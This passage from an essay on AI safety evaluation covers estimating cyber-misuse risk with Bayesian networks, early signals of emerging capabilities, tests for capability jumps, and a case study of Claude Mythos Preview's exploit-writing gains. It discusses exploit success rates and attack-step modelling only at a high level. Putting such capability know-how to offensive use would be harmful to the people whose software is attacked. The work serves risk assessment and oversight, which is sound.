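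Experts can share errors just as tests can. One expert in the more worried group raised their estimate from 40 to 55 percent after the discussion of that task. The discussion may have corrected a mistake, but it also made the estimates less independent, so the five experts may have provided little more than two independent opinions. The sample was also small, since only seven people completed the exercise and the researchers excluded two for misreading the question. Murray and colleagues recommend using uplift studies and combining evaluation methods whose weaknesses are independent.

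SaferAI's next study covered whole attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built Bayesian networks for nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a state. Each network estimates yearly damage from four quantities:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

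The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step. Estimators gave values for every quantity that AI might change, at different levels of AI performance on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities. Nine human experts made these estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. The researchers also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make estimates for all nine scenarios, prompting it to answer as five different security specialists.

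The networks account for some forms of dependence. The experts estimated each step assuming that the previous one had succeeded, which matters because attackers who succeed at one step are probably more skilled. Suppose half of all attackers succeed at each of three steps 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. Multiplying the average success rate of 50 percent across the three steps gives 12.5 percent, but the true rate for the whole attack is (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2, or 36.5 percent. Ignoring the dependence here would make the attack look much less likely than it is, whereas ignoring it when tests share errors makes the evaluator too confident.

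The researchers also avoided counting the same obstacle twice. In some scenarios, for example, they left out evading defences as a separate step because the probabilities for other steps already included it. To combine the estimates, they drew random values thousands of times by computer, taking all the values in each draw from the same expert. An expert who expects many attackers may also expect heavy damage, and mixing experts' values would hide how much their overall predictions differ.

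The networks leave out other dependencies. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out SaferAI's method, acknowledges that a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers, but the networks don't link the two. It also considers copulas, functions that specify how quantities vary together without changing their individual distributions, but omits them for simplicity.

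In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The estimates fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. This drop was partly an artefact, because the model's estimates had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baselines, which lowered the averages. In the ransomware scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk than the model did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The results may still help developers decide which steps of an attack to study next.

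The five simulated specialists also varied less than the human experts. This could reflect real agreement, but they all run on the same model, so they probably share many errors and are worth far fewer than five independent opinions.

Language models have some skill at related estimates. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) hid one AI agent's score on a cyber benchmark and asked a panel of simulated experts to predict it from the other agents' scores. With two frontier models of the time, the correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.98 across three benchmarks. But the panellists' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39 to 80 percent of the time. When Lorenz and Fritz used the method to repeat both SaferAI studies, it agreed with the human panels on most quantities and disagreed most on open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers. (Fritz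 also worked on SaferAI's nine scenarios.) Predictions of benchmark scores are also much easier to check than predictions of damage, so good results on benchmark scores are weak evidence about damage estimates.

Jackson and colleagues want to use Bayesian networks for capability thresholds. They criticise current cyber thresholds for classing a model as risky above a cut-off and safe below it, without giving probabilities. A network could show how near a model is to an intolerable risk and which change in capability or defence would matter most. They admit that data are scarce and that someone must keep revising the network as attacks change. They suggest checking whether a network given only earlier data would have predicted later incidents. That would be a much better test than asking experts whether the network looks reasonable.

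None of this work yet solves the problem of combining several benchmarks. SaferAI's networks link each quantity to only one benchmark, because experts would otherwise have to consider every combination of scores. With five levels per benchmark, two benchmarks have 25 combinations and three have 125. Murray and colleagues suggest adding hidden factors instead. For example, a network could include a variable for hacking ability that influences the scores on both Cybench and BountyBench. Experts would then only need to estimate how harm depends on that ability. The network would also need a variable for errors that the two benchmarks share, or it would count those errors twice.

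## Choosing signals that move before the capability appears

An estimate of what a model can do today gives no warning about the next model. To get that warning, a developer needs a signal that rises while models still fail at the dangerous task itself. Such signals can exist because models may improve for years at the skills a task requires before any model completes the whole task.

### Why steady progress can look sudden

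Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model must get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability p^20.

| Success at each step (%) | Whole task completed (%) | Average steps completed before the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 90 | 12 | 7.9 |
| 95 | 36 | 12.2 |
| 98 | 67 | 16.3 |

An evaluator who recorded only completed tasks would see almost no successes until the model's success rate at each step reached 80 percent. Over the next 18 points, the model would go from almost always failing the task to completing it two-thirds of the time. The partial-credit score in the last column was already at 4 steps when the completion rate was 1 percent.

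The independence assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the model can notice a failed step and retry it once, with the same chance of success. An 80 percent chance of success per step becomes 96 percent, and the chance of completing a 20-step task rises from 1 to 44 percent. A better scaffold could cause that rise without any change in the model.

Steps also differ in difficulty. If a model succeeds at 19 steps 99 percent of the time and at one step 5 percent of the time, its average success rate per step is 94 percent. If all 20 steps had that success rate, the model would have a 31 percent chance of finishing the task, but its actual chance is 4 percent. If the hard step then improves to 95 percent, the average rises by less than 5 points, while the chance of finishing the task rises from 4 to 78 percent.

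### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) describes tasks on which small models do no better than chance and models above a certain size suddenly do much better. It calls these abilities emergent. If dangerous capabilities appear in the same way, tests on smaller models give no warning of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden jumps in ability may come from the choice of score. An exact-match score gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, while the probability a model assigns to the right answer can rise gradually. They predicted how changing the score would change the performance curves, and confirmed the predictions on OpenAI's GPT-3 models and on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from many researchers. They also made vision models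 appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them in a similar way.

Sparse data can also make a steep but smooth curve look like a jump, if no model falls on the steep part. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, point out that earlier studies often had about five models spread over many orders of magnitude of training compute.

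A better metric doesn't always remove the jump, however. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) measured the probability of the right answer on two standard question sets, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, and still found a flat stretch followed by a turn. They add that the outcome people care about may be all-or-nothing; an exploit that is 90 percent correct, for example, may not work at all.

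A capability can be hard to forecast even when its score improves smoothly. If a trend predicts 95 percent success per step next year, give or take 3 points, then success on the 20-step task could be anywhere from 19 to 67 percent. The evaluator also has to know how many steps there are and which is hardest. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that harsh scoring can hide progress, but a dangerous capability may still be hard to predict with better scoring. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still lists discontinuous leaps among the things scaling laws often fail to anticipate.

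### Partial credit and the probability of a solution

The simplest early signal is partial credit on a task, such as Meta's count of the intermediate steps that models completed on its practice machines. The evaluator has to report each step separately, because an average can hide a step that the model almost always fails.

The evaluator can also take a correct solution and calculate the probability the model assigns to it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. If the 20 steps were 20 tokens, the natural logarithm would be −13.9 at 50 percent per token, −4.5 at 80 percent and −0.4 at 98 percent. Most of this rise comes before the model succeeds in even 1 percent of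 its attempts, which is the property an early signal needs.

Outsiders often can't see a commercial model's token probabilities. They can run many attempts instead, although this gets expensive. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has only an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, but a 95 percent chance in 300.

When a model is scored by the probability it assigns to a reference solution, it sees the correct text before every token, so the score doesn't show whether it could have produced that text alone or recovered from its own mistake. The score can also be low because the model favors a different solution that works equally well. I expect both problems to matter more for long agent tasks than for short questions.

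### Predicting from other benchmarks

Ruan and colleagues looked for the early signal in benchmarks on which models already vary. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks and reduced them to three principal components, which together accounted for about 97 percent of the variation. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from the components to a harder target task:

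predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃ + a)),

where S₁ to S₃ are a model's component scores and the fit determines the weights b₁ to b₃ and the constant a. They call the result an observational scaling law, because it needs no new training runs.

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve on 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. They divided the two groups at the training compute of Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. The targets included four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, among them unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two arithmetic tasks, so many of the weaker models were already near-perfect that the researchers cut the compute limit to a quarter. The predictions were close, and much better than predictions from training compute. In many cases, the researchers could predict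 where scores began to rise sharply from models that scored only slightly above chance.

They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up, which is good evidence that the researchers hadn't simply adjusted the curve until it fitted, though four months is a short period.

The evidence on agents is thinner. Ruan and colleagues predicted overall scores on two collections of agent tasks, holding out the top tenth of models. The held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and GPT-4 alone on the other. The predictions were accurate, and much of the weight in them was on the score from HumanEval, a coding test. With only one or two models to predict, some of this accuracy could be luck.

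In an experiment on prompting techniques, 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, so an evaluator could try the method with a target test that is too expensive to run on dozens of models. But some of the models have to score above the test's floor. If every model scores zero, a curve that rises next year fits the data as well as one that never rises.

### Fine-tuning a weaker model

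Snell and colleagues studied this case, in which every available model still fails. They found that fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, makes the skill appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. With more examples, it appears in even weaker models.

They describe a model by its pretraining loss, L, which measures how badly it predicts text, so lower is better. Performance on the task is flat until the loss falls to a point E, then rises in a straight line:

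performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where A is the slope and B the score from guessing. The starting point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C.

The researchers fine-tune several versions of a weak model on different amounts of data, fit k, α and C, and extend the curve down to the handful of examples that would fit in a prompt. Suppose the fit gives k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.75. The skill appears at a loss of 2.10 with 1,000 examples, 1.98 with 100 and 1.83 with 5. If the best current model has a loss of 1.95, it fails when prompted with five examples but shows some skill after training on 100. The researchers would forecast that a future model will show the skill with only the five-example prompt once its loss falls below 1.83.

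The main test fitted the curve on versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted starting point was within 0.1 units of loss of the actual one. A further test left out the strongest of the small versions to see how early the forecast would still have worked.

| Benchmark | Furthest successful forecast (multiple of training compute) |
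|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 |

This isn't much warning. METR's template policy calls for a new evaluation whenever effective compute grows fourfold, so the best of these forecasts would reach roughly to the next evaluation and the worst would fall well short. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with the thousandfold range OpenAI reported for GPT-4, which was for skills that smaller models already had to some degree.

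They also tried a harder programming benchmark, APPS, on which all three Llama 2 models scored below 0.2 percent. Fine-tuning again made the skill appear at a smaller scale, and they predicted that without fine-tuning it would appear at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). Nobody can check this prediction, because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

Besides helping with forecasts, fine-tuning tests for a current risk, because an attacker who has the weights can fine-tune the model too. If a weak model becomes dangerous after fine-tuning on 100 examples and its weights are public, it is already a problem, regardless of the forecast for its successors.

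### Choosing proxy tasks by relevance and robustness

A developer partway through training may want to know which of several training plans will give the best result on a skill that hasn't appeared yet. *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) proposed answering this with proxy tasks that models can already do early in training. The target skill was tool use, and there were 42 candidate tasks.

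Each candidate task gets two scores, relevance (C) and robustness (R). C is the correlation between the candidate and the target across finished models. R comes from two sets of small models trained from scratch. Models in the first set are trained on different data sources, while those in the second differ only by chance, for instance in their random starting values. R is the variance of the models' scores on the task in the first set divided by the variance in the second. On C3, a reading test, the variances were 52 and 0.9, so R was about 57. On OCNLI, a test of logical inference, they were 7.2 and 8.2, so R was below 1 and a difference between two training plans could easily have been noise.

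Candidates that fall below a minimum on either score drop out. The weight of each remaining task is

W = C × f(R) / (sum of C × f(R) over all remaining tasks),

where f is an S-shaped function that stops one huge value of R from dominating. The forecast is the weighted average of the early scores.

*Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges* (2026) reported fuller results. It compared six training plans at each of two model sizes, which makes 15 pairs of plans per size, and counted how many pairs the forecast put in the wrong order on T-Eval, a test of tool use. Guessing would get an average of 7.5 of the 15 pairs wrong at each size.

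| Training data used so far (trillions of tokens) | Pairs wrong, 1.8-billion-parameter models | Pairs wrong, 7-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 2.4 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.6 (end of pretraining) | 0 | 1 |

The excellent results come at or near the end of pretraining, after most of the budget has been spent. They still come before the fine-tuning that makes tool use visible, so the paper's title is fair, but they give little warning. Simpler forecasts did worse at the end of pretraining. Ranking plans by how well the models predicted text got 6 of 15 pairs wrong for the smaller models, and extrapolating a scaling law got 10 wrong.

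A forecast of the order also doesn't predict the size of the change. Between the smaller and the larger models, the weighted proxy score rose by between 4 and 5 points on average, from about 47 to 52. The T-Eval score, which measures tool use, more than doubled, rising by more than 35 points from about 23 to 58. A safety team watching the proxy score would have seen only a modest improvement.

### Newer tests on reasoning and agent tasks

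In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (May 2026), Patel, Reddy and colleagues refined the idea of scoring a model on a written solution. They feed the model a solution from an expert (a person or a stronger model) and calculate ten statistics at each token, such as whether the expert's token is among the model's top five choices. They then average each statistic in eight ways to get 80 proxy metrics. Some of these averages give more weight to rare tokens or to points where the model is unsure.

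In one of three tests, they learned a combination of metrics on some of six hard benchmarks and used it to rank 18 reasoning models on the others. The average rank correlation with the true scores was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. In another test, they used the metrics on tiny models to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better large model, and they were right for more than 85 percent of the pairs drawn from 25 datasets. Getting the same accuracy from the tiny models' benchmark scores took about 10,000 times as much compute.

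In the last test, which is the closest to an early warning, Patel and colleagues fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps of one 7-billion-parameter model and predicted its accuracy after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. Forecasts from the new metrics had a typical error of 2.4 percentage points over ten benchmarks, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. They had the smallest error on only five of the ten, so their advantage is mainly that they avoid very large errors. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single model on fairly easy multiple-choice tests and did not try agent tasks.

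In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (July 2026) predicted the scores of 14 models on four agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, from about 100 short questions. They picked the questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks, preferring questions whose results tracked the agent score and questions that captured the main differences between models. A linear regression then turned the answers into a predicted score. The average error was below 4 points, and the predictions ranked about 85 percent of model pairs correctly, for less than 1 percent of the cost of the full tests.

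This supports the earlier finding by Ruan and colleagues that ordinary benchmarks contain a lot of information about agent performance. But it isn't a forecast, because Song and colleagues predicted each model's agent score from the other 13 models, some of which may have been stronger or newer. The 19 benchmarks also contain nearly 60,000 questions, so with only 14 models, some questions will track the agent score by chance. A fairer test of early warning would be to choose the questions using this year's models and then predict the agent scores of next year's.

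Plain loss is trusted less as a guide than it used to be. It still works for comparing versions of one model trained on the same data, as Snell and colleagues did, but it was a poor guide across the varied reasoning models that Patel and colleagues tested. Patel and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues, which found that only a minority of scaling laws for benchmark scores extrapolate reliably.

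*How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) predicted BIG-bench scores and explained 95 percent of the variation when it held out results at random. The figure fell to 86 percent when it held out whole model families and whole tasks together. Emergent tasks were harder to predict than others, and predictions for them were accurate only in particular cases, such as when the data included a related emergent task.

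### What changes with dangerous capabilities

None of these studies predicted a dangerous capability. Snell and colleagues mention biological risk and malicious software as reasons to want forecasts, but they predicted performance on school arithmetic, grammar and similar tasks. In nearly every case, the researchers knew the target task, could score it automatically and could check their predictions against models that succeeded at it. An evaluator worried about a new kind of attack may have none of these advantages.

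| Early signal | What it requires | Difficulty with a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | Steps that an evaluator can score separately | The list may omit the step that matters most |
| Probability of an expert solution | A complete written solution | The solution is itself hazardous |
| Prediction from other benchmarks | Some models that already succeed now and then | There may be none |
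| Fine-tuning | Examples of the task and access to the weights | The evaluator has to create a more dangerous model |
| Weighted proxy tasks | Target scores for many finished models | A safe stand-in for the target may not track the harm |

A safe stand-in can avoid several of these difficulties. For example, an evaluator could fine-tune a model to exploit old, patched software flaws and forecast that skill instead. The forecast's value then depends on how closely the stand-in tracks the dangerous capability, so the stand-in needs the validity checks described earlier.

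A change in training method can make any of these forecasts wrong, because each assumes that the relation between signal and target stays the same. Zhang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. Snell and colleagues warn that a model with a different architecture, or one trained on another model's outputs, may have different skills at the same loss. Ruan and colleagues found an example in Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained largely on synthetic text. These models began to benefit from step-by-step reasoning much earlier than other model families did, but then improved more slowly.

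Suppose a developer adds a stage of training that teaches a model to check its work and redo failed steps. The pretraining loss doesn't change, because pretraining is already over. But in the 20-step example, allowing one retry per failed step would raise the model's success rate from 1 to 44 percent. An evaluator who forecast from loss would get no warning. After a change like this, the developer should stop relying on the old curve, run the expensive test, and fit a new curve once several models of the new type exist.

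The forecast also fails if the decisive step has no proxy. Statistical selection can't detect the gap because it only ranks the candidates it is given, and it will always produce a best ten. In the laboratory trial described earlier, many novices used the wrong DNA fragments, and the models' high scores on virology questions did not indicate that this would happen. The list of steps has to come from people who know the work, and it's worth asking them which step capable people have failed at in the past.

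### A rule for choosing early signals

The evaluator should measure each bottleneck step separately and watch the lowest score, not the average. In the example with 19 easy steps and one hard one, only the hard step is worth tracking. If its success rate rose from 5 to 20 percent, the evaluator would know that the whole task was becoming feasible, even though the average had risen by less than one point.

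For each of these steps, the evaluator should keep tests that today's models mostly fail, because scores on tests they mostly pass can't rise much further. Occasional success is more useful than constant failure, since a test the best model passes in 2 to 20 percent of attempts (a rough range, not an established one) already gives a trend to follow. Where every model scores zero, the evaluator can split the step further, run several hundred attempts, or fine-tune a model on a safe version to see how close it is to having the skill.

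Before trusting a signal, the evaluator should fit it on older models and check whether it predicts the capabilities of newer ones, since splitting the models at random makes almost any signal look more predictive than it is. If no bottleneck step has a signal that passes this check, the developer has no early warning for that threat and should plan to run the full test on every new model.

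## Detecting a capability jump and setting alert thresholds

A developer with no early signal for a threat learns about a capability jump only by testing the model in which it occurs. The evaluator then has to judge from a few noisy scores whether the trend has changed. The developer also needs an alert threshold low enough to leave time to put safeguards in place, even if the next model is far ahead of the trend.

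### Comparing the slope before and after a break

The simplest test for a change of pace is to fit two straight lines to capability scores over time, one before a chosen date (the breakpoint) and one after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so it is 1 if the pace hasn't changed and 2 if it has doubled.

Suppose a developer releases a model every three months, and the six models score 130, 133, 137, 140, 143 and 152 on an index like the ECI. The last gain was nine points, while the earlier ones were three or four. An evaluator could place the breakpoint at the third, fourth or fifth model and include that model in the lines fitted before and after it.

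| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third model | 14.0 | 19.2 | 1.4 |
| Fourth model | 13.6 | 24.0 | 1.8 |
| Fifth model | 13.2 | 36.0 | 2.7 |

All three ratios come from the same surprising score. An early breakpoint reduces that score's effect because the second line is also fitted to several ordinary models. The latest breakpoint leaves only two points for the second line, which fits them perfectly however noisy they are. The ratio also depends on when models are released, and if the developer had released the last model three months later, the ratio in the bottom row would have been 1.4 instead of 2.7.

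The test also can't distinguish a single step from a lasting acceleration when only one model is above the trend. After a step, progress resumes at the old pace from a higher level, so the seventh model in the example would score about 155. If the acceleration lasted, it would score 161. The evaluator has to wait for that model's score to tell which has happened.

### How quickly the test detects an acceleration

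*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the ECI, tested this approach on simulated data with known answers. The simulated models improved at a steady rate until a set date and then two, four or eight times as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old rate. The paper's example had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks. Each model was tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers dropped scores close to 0 or 100 percent. They estimated capabilities from the remaining scores, used a computer to find the best-fitting breakpoint, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the breakpoint divided by the slope before it was above a set limit.

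With moderate noise, the test detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when every model accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27 percent faster when all models accelerated than when only some did. Surprisingly, larger accelerations were not much easier to detect.

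The test also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the period. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation.

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much an alarm should change the estimated probability that progress has accelerated. Suppose that probability starts at 10 percent, and the test would detect 90 percent of real accelerations (an invented figure). With a 38 percent false alarm rate, an alarm raises the probability to only 21 percent, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to less than 2 percent. The test is therefore much better at ruling out an acceleration than at confirming one, provided that it does detect most of them.

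The simulated delay of two to three months is probably too optimistic for a single developer. At sixty models a year, 10 to 15 new ones appear in that time, whereas one developer may release one or two. The simulation also included a steady supply of harder benchmarks, which evaluators of frontier models often lack.

On real data, the same procedure placed a breakpoint in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on the paper's original scale. The ratio, 1.95, was just under the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set for acceleration, although they note that METR's time horizons sped up by a similar amount in the same year. Under a strict rule, the result would have been reported as no acceleration, which is a good reason to publish the ratio along with the verdict.

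### Claude Mythos Preview on several indicators

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available to the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. The model is a useful case because evaluators have compared it, or close relatives of it, with several different trends.

Anthropic built its own version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To fit the trend, it used only its own models that set a new record, each at its best setting. It calculated the slope ratio with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got results from 1.86 to 4.3. Whether the pace had more than doubled therefore depended on the breakpoint, as in the invented example.

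Distance from the trend is easier to interpret than the ratio. In its later system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend line that rose 13.6 points a year. That puts the model about five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked only at cybersecurity. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a score called the Cyber-ECI. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap slightly, but even the lower end of Mythos Preview's interval is well above the trend.

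Epoch AI's general index has no score for Mythos Preview. The closest substitute is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June alongside Mythos 5. Epoch AI gives Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90 percent interval of 159.3 to 165.8. It also reports that the best score among all developers has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A straight line through the eleven record scores from then until March 2026 reaches 161.1 on the day of Fable 5's release. Fable 5 was therefore just over a month ahead of the trend, and its interval includes the trend's value for that day.

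Comparing Fable 5 with Anthropic's own models in the same data gives a different result. A line through Anthropic's eight record scores from June 2024 to February 2026 reaches 158.1 on the same day, so Fable 5 was nearly four months ahead of that line.

| Model and measure | Trend used for comparison | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Anthropic's index | Anthropic's own record models | About 5 |
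| Mythos Preview, Cyber-ECI | Cyber scores since early 2025 | 7 (interval 3 to 13) |
| Fable 5, Epoch AI's general index | Record models from all developers | About 1 |
| Fable 5, Epoch AI's general index | Anthropic's own record models | Nearly 4 |

Technology writer Ramez Naam also argued that the jump was less impressive than it looked. He used a Claude model to convert Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale. At least one converted score doesn't match the published one, so his conversion is weak evidence, and the scores for Fable 5 are a better guide.

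### Why the indicators disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of trend. Anthropic's models had been behind the best models from other developers, so a model that caught up was a large jump for Anthropic and a small one for the field. A developer needs its own trend to tell whether its research has sped up, while a government that wants to know what attackers could soon obtain needs the trend for all developers.

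Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as the greatest uncertainty in its result. Another reasonable set could have emphasised the model's strengths more or less. To estimate the margin of error, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80 percent of the benchmarks. This measures how much the result depends on individual benchmarks, but it can't reveal a bias in the whole collection, because every refit draws from that collection.

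Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's error bars are wide. If the newest model always has the fewest suitable tests, every new model might look like a break in the trend. Anthropic checked for this by refitting the index as of each past release date, using only the data available then. Other developers should copy this check, though Anthropic gives no figures for the outcome.

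Saturated tests made Mythos Preview look closer to GPT-5.5 than it was. The two models scored about the same on several of the cyber benchmarks first used to compare them, because both were near the maximum. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview essentially saturates Cybench and CyberGym. Much of its lead on the Cyber-ECI comes from harder tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which appeared after those comparisons.

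The highest attainable score on a new test can be uncertain. ExploitGym contains 898 real software flaws, and its developers estimate that 60 to 70 percent of them allow an attacker to run code of their choice. Epoch AI therefore treated 65 percent as a perfect score, and found that any assumed maximum of 50 percent or more gave much the same result.

Some people were also comparing a different model, because several evaluations had used an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview. That checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. An external evaluator who tests a checkpoint should record exactly which version it was and repeat the most important tests on the final model.

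Missing results had the opposite effect. The UK AI Security Institute reported that the April version completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Epoch AI had to leave this result, one of the clearest signs of a jump, out of its composite index because the index uses the average number of steps completed, which the institute had not published.

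### A jump in writing exploits, but perhaps not in finding flaws

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit for it. The Cyber-ECI mostly measures exploit writing. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark of models' ability to find flaws in source code, so it looked at real-world records instead.

Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. Organisations were searching much harder than before, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget, so the rise is weaker evidence of a jump in the ability to find flaws than it looks.

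Results from curl, a widely used data transfer tool, support this explanation. Its maintainers had reportedly already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. This one case isn't conclusive, because after so much checking there may have been little left to find.

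Epoch AI concludes that exploit writing improved a lot, but that the improvement in finding flaws on a fixed budget is unclear. An evaluator has to divide counts of real events by a measure of effort, such as spending or hours of searching, before treating a rise as a gain in capability.

### Whether AI research caused the acceleration

Anthropic watches its slope ratio because one of its capability thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. If overall progress hasn't accelerated, AI can hardly have doubled its pace, so Anthropic uses the trend to rule out that the threshold has been reached. When the slope did rise, Anthropic had to look for the cause, and it gave four reasons for thinking that AI was not responsible.

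The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's interviews with the people behind the gains it could identify, who confirmed that they had made them without much help from the AI models of the time. The public can't check this because Anthropic keeps the research details confidential, although it gave external reviewers more information.

It also points out that the slope measures past progress. Mythos Preview couldn't have accelerated its own development, so any AI contribution to that progress came from earlier, weaker models. This is true, but it gives no reassurance about Mythos Preview and is a reason to examine the next models more closely.

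The third reason concerns productivity. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argues that overall progress speeds up by much less, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimates that doubling the pace of progress through productivity gains would take about ten times the uplift it observed.

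This argument depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to output raised to some power. If doubling the pace takes a fortyfold gain in output, as Anthropic's figures imply, the power is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has estimated that a fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.75. That implies a power of 0.4, which puts the threshold much closer, since a gain of less than sixfold would double the pace. Nobody has measured the power well enough to say which estimate is right, and the staff's own estimates of their productivity may also be wrong.

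Finally, Anthropic followed up on early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and in some cases the model had carried out a plan that a person had specified.

Anthropic describes the four reasons as independent, but all of them rely on the judgement of its own staff, who could share the same blind spots. The reasons still make it fairly likely that people caused most of the jump. The jump is equally dangerous whoever caused it, because a model that can write exploits is just as useful to an attacker.

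### What later models showed

If the faster pace had continued, later models should have moved further and further from the old trend. But Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were both on the trend from before Mythos Preview. In Epoch AI's public scores, both models are also within about 0.1 points of the line through Anthropic's earlier records.

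These results don't lower Anthropic's slope ratio, because the ratio is calculated only from models that set a new record. An evaluator who watched only the ratio would have missed two pieces of evidence that the jump had not spread to Anthropic's other models. It makes sense to plot every major release, and to keep a separate trend for each model size if the developer sells several sizes.

Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend. It scored 162.1 on Anthropic's index, with a 95 percent interval of 158.0 to 167.3, and Mythos 5 scored 161.3. Anthropic doesn't interpret this as a further change of slope, but says the evidence is not conclusive. Up to that point, a single step was the better explanation. Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on Epoch AI's index by November, which is a reason to reconsider that explanation. The line through the earlier records from all developers would not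 reach 174 until about May 2027. Refits of the index may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were level on the general index but differed in their ability to attack software. In one of Anthropic's tests, each model had 250 attempts to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into a working exploit.

| Model | Attempts with at least partial progress (%) | Attempts with a full exploit (%) |
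|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 68.8 | 8.8 |
| Opus 5 | 87.2 | 52.4 |
| Mythos 5 | 90.0 | 88.4 |

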